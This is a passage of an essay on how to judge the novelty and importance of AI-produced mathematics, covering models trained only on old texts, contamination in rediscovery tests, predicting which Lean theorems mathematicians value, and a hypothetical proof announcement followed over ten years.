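We could test a model's foresight without waiting decades by training it only on texts up to a chosen year, then checking whether it discovers later results or recognises their importance. Demis Hassabis has asked whether a model trained on texts up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) describes a project called Machina Mirabilis as a recent attempt at this test.

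In a mathematical version, we might give Heegner's 1952 paper to a model trained only on texts from 1952 or earlier and ask whether the paper's method was worth developing. If the model could regularly distinguish papers whose methods proved worth developing from those that stayed forgotten, we would have a reason to trust its assessments of new results.

An ordinary model can't take this test, because its training data already covers what happened. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows how misleading this can be. In one experiment, a language model had to say which of two rival explanations reinterpreted the evidence. Three of the five cases came from the history of science, such as Einstein's relativity against Lorentz's theory of the aether, and the experimenters made up the other two. The model chose correctly in 87% of trials with the real names, but in only 48%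 when the experimenters disguised them, which is no better than guessing. Even with the names disguised, it recognised relativity every time, apparently from the formula alone.

Several groups have therefore trained models on old texts. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931 in *Introducing talkie*. They suggest testing whether such a model could arrive at later discoveries, such as those in Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation, but don't report that it has. In an early experiment, models of this kind were given some example computer programs and then tested on writing new ones. They managed only very simple programs. One solution reversed a cipher by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

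Keeping later knowledge out of a model's training data is difficult, because old books can contain modern introductions and digital copies can carry the wrong date. Talkie had information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the founding of the United Nations, both of which came after its cutoff. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a test for such leaks that asks models about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. A model that can recall events from after its cutoff was probably trained on later text.

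Poor scans are another handicap. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on the raw output of conventional scanning software learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. So if one of these models fails to rediscover a theory, we learn little about how original the theory was. A claimed success would be more informative, but only if a thorough search found no leaks.

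Recent results are easier to use because modern models can attempt the same problems. Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *OpenFrontiers*, tested seven AI agents on 40 problems that people or AI had solved in 2026. With three hours per problem and no access to outside sources, each agent solved between zero and seven. With internet access, each solved up to 27, but 167 of the 181 total successes came from attempts that had looked up a published solution.

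Even if a model's training ended before a solution appeared, contamination is possible. AI had supplied the key mathematics for half of the 110 solved problems in the full collection, and later models from the company whose AI did the work may have learned from it. Yao and colleagues therefore also give scores that exclude such problems and any solved before the model's training ended. The best agent, GPT-6.1 Sol, solved four of the 15 problems that remained.

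A rediscovery test like this could help judge novelty within days. If an older model finds the same solution without help, the solution was probably close to what people already knew. Three problems with short solutions found by people accounted for 44 of the 53 successes without live internet access, which fits this idea.

A model's failure is weaker evidence, because it may depend on how the examiners run the test. GPT-6.1 Sol solved two problems when it could stop at any point, and seven when the software kept prompting it to continue. A company could therefore make its result look more original by giving an older model too little time to reproduce it, and a critic could make the result look trivial by putting a hint in the prompt.

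### Can AI predict what mathematicians will value?

The most detailed evidence comes from *What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026), a study of the theorems that mathematicians single out in Lean's library. For example, contributors list the main results of each file, and others compile lists of notable theorems or refer to a theorem by name. Gangloff trained a simple statistical model to predict these choices from features such as proof length. He also asked a language model how significant mathematicians would consider each theorem.

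Given two theorems from the same subject, one that a contributor listed as a main result and one that nobody listed, the statistical model ranked the listed theorem higher 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The language model reached 76% when given only the statement, and the two models together reached 81%. The language model dated from 2024, so current models might do better.

The same features worked for all three groups of people. When Gangloff replaced each group's separate weights with one shared set, the success rate on main results fell only from 78.3% to 75.8%. The shared weights kept 91% of the improvement over guessing (25.8 of 28.3 percentage points), and at least 98% for the other two groups. Mathematicians' tastes may vary less than they seem to, at least within this library.

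Predicting later use was harder. Gangloff tried to predict which theorems in papers from 2010 to 2018 would be cited by later papers. The statistical model was right 57% of the time and the language model 59%. How a paper presented its theorems, mainly which ones it stated in the introduction, predicted citations slightly better, at about 63%. AI may therefore help to sort a large batch of results, but its predictions are far too weak to decide whether a particular theorem will matter.

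It was also hard to predict which definitions contributors would list as the main ones in a file. The statistical model reached 61% and the language model 55%, while counting how often people later used each definition gave 68%. For theorems, later use added almost nothing to the prediction. Gangloff concludes that hindsight is needed to judge the value of definitions but not of theorems. That may be true when predicting which theorems people single out, but Szemerédi's theorem and Heegner's method show that judging a theorem's wider importance can also require hindsight.

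AI developers could exploit any such score once they started training on it. The statistical model gives higher scores to proofs that are long compared with their statements and draw on several subjects. AI proofs are often very long, so a minor theorem with a bloated proof might score highly. The long and short formal proofs of the Riemann hypothesis would probably also get different scores.

Asking a language model directly avoids this problem, but different models can give different answers. Barkeshli and colleagues asked three models to rate five mathematical discovery systems against ten criteria. When asked whether AlphaEvolve proposes new definitions, Claude answered no, Gemini answered yes and ChatGPT answered partly.

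### An invented announcement

Suppose a company announces that its AI has proved a 1994 conjecture about networks. It releases a 30-page paper, a Lean proof and a log of 40 attempts, one of which succeeded. Specialists had already rated the problem a "solid result", and somebody had published a formal statement of it the year before.

After a day, outsiders have checked the proof against that earlier statement, so they can be confident that it is correct. A quick search finds no previous solution, so the answer is probably new, but nobody can yet tell whether the method is new. The advance rating is the best available guide to the result's importance. One success in 40 attempts shows that the AI was not guessing blindly, but it gives little evidence about whether the AI understood why the proof works.

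After a month, a specialist has found the key lemma in a 2011 paper on electrical circuits, and the solution now looks like a new combination of known ideas. An older model, working offline, has also solved the problem in three of 40 attempts, so the problem was easier than people thought, though no less important. One of the company's researchers has given a talk on the proof and answered questions without preparation, which shows that people understand it. Examiners have repeatedly asked the AI ten questions about what happens if various assumptions are weakened, and it answered eight of them correctly every time. This is good evidence that it understands this proof, but not that it understands the whole subject.

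After a year, 60 papers cite the result. The company wrote some of them, and many others change only a detail of the result. But two independent teams have used the lemma to answer old questions about error-correcting codes. Specialists now have good reason to rate the result more highly than they did in advance, and they keep the original rating on record.

Ten years later, textbooks give a three-page proof of the lemma and leave the conjecture as an exercise, so mathematicians can say that the lemma mattered more than the problem the AI set out to solve. If nobody had used the lemma by then, they could reasonably call the result minor, but they might still be wrong, since mathematicians took about 30 years to take up Heegner's method.
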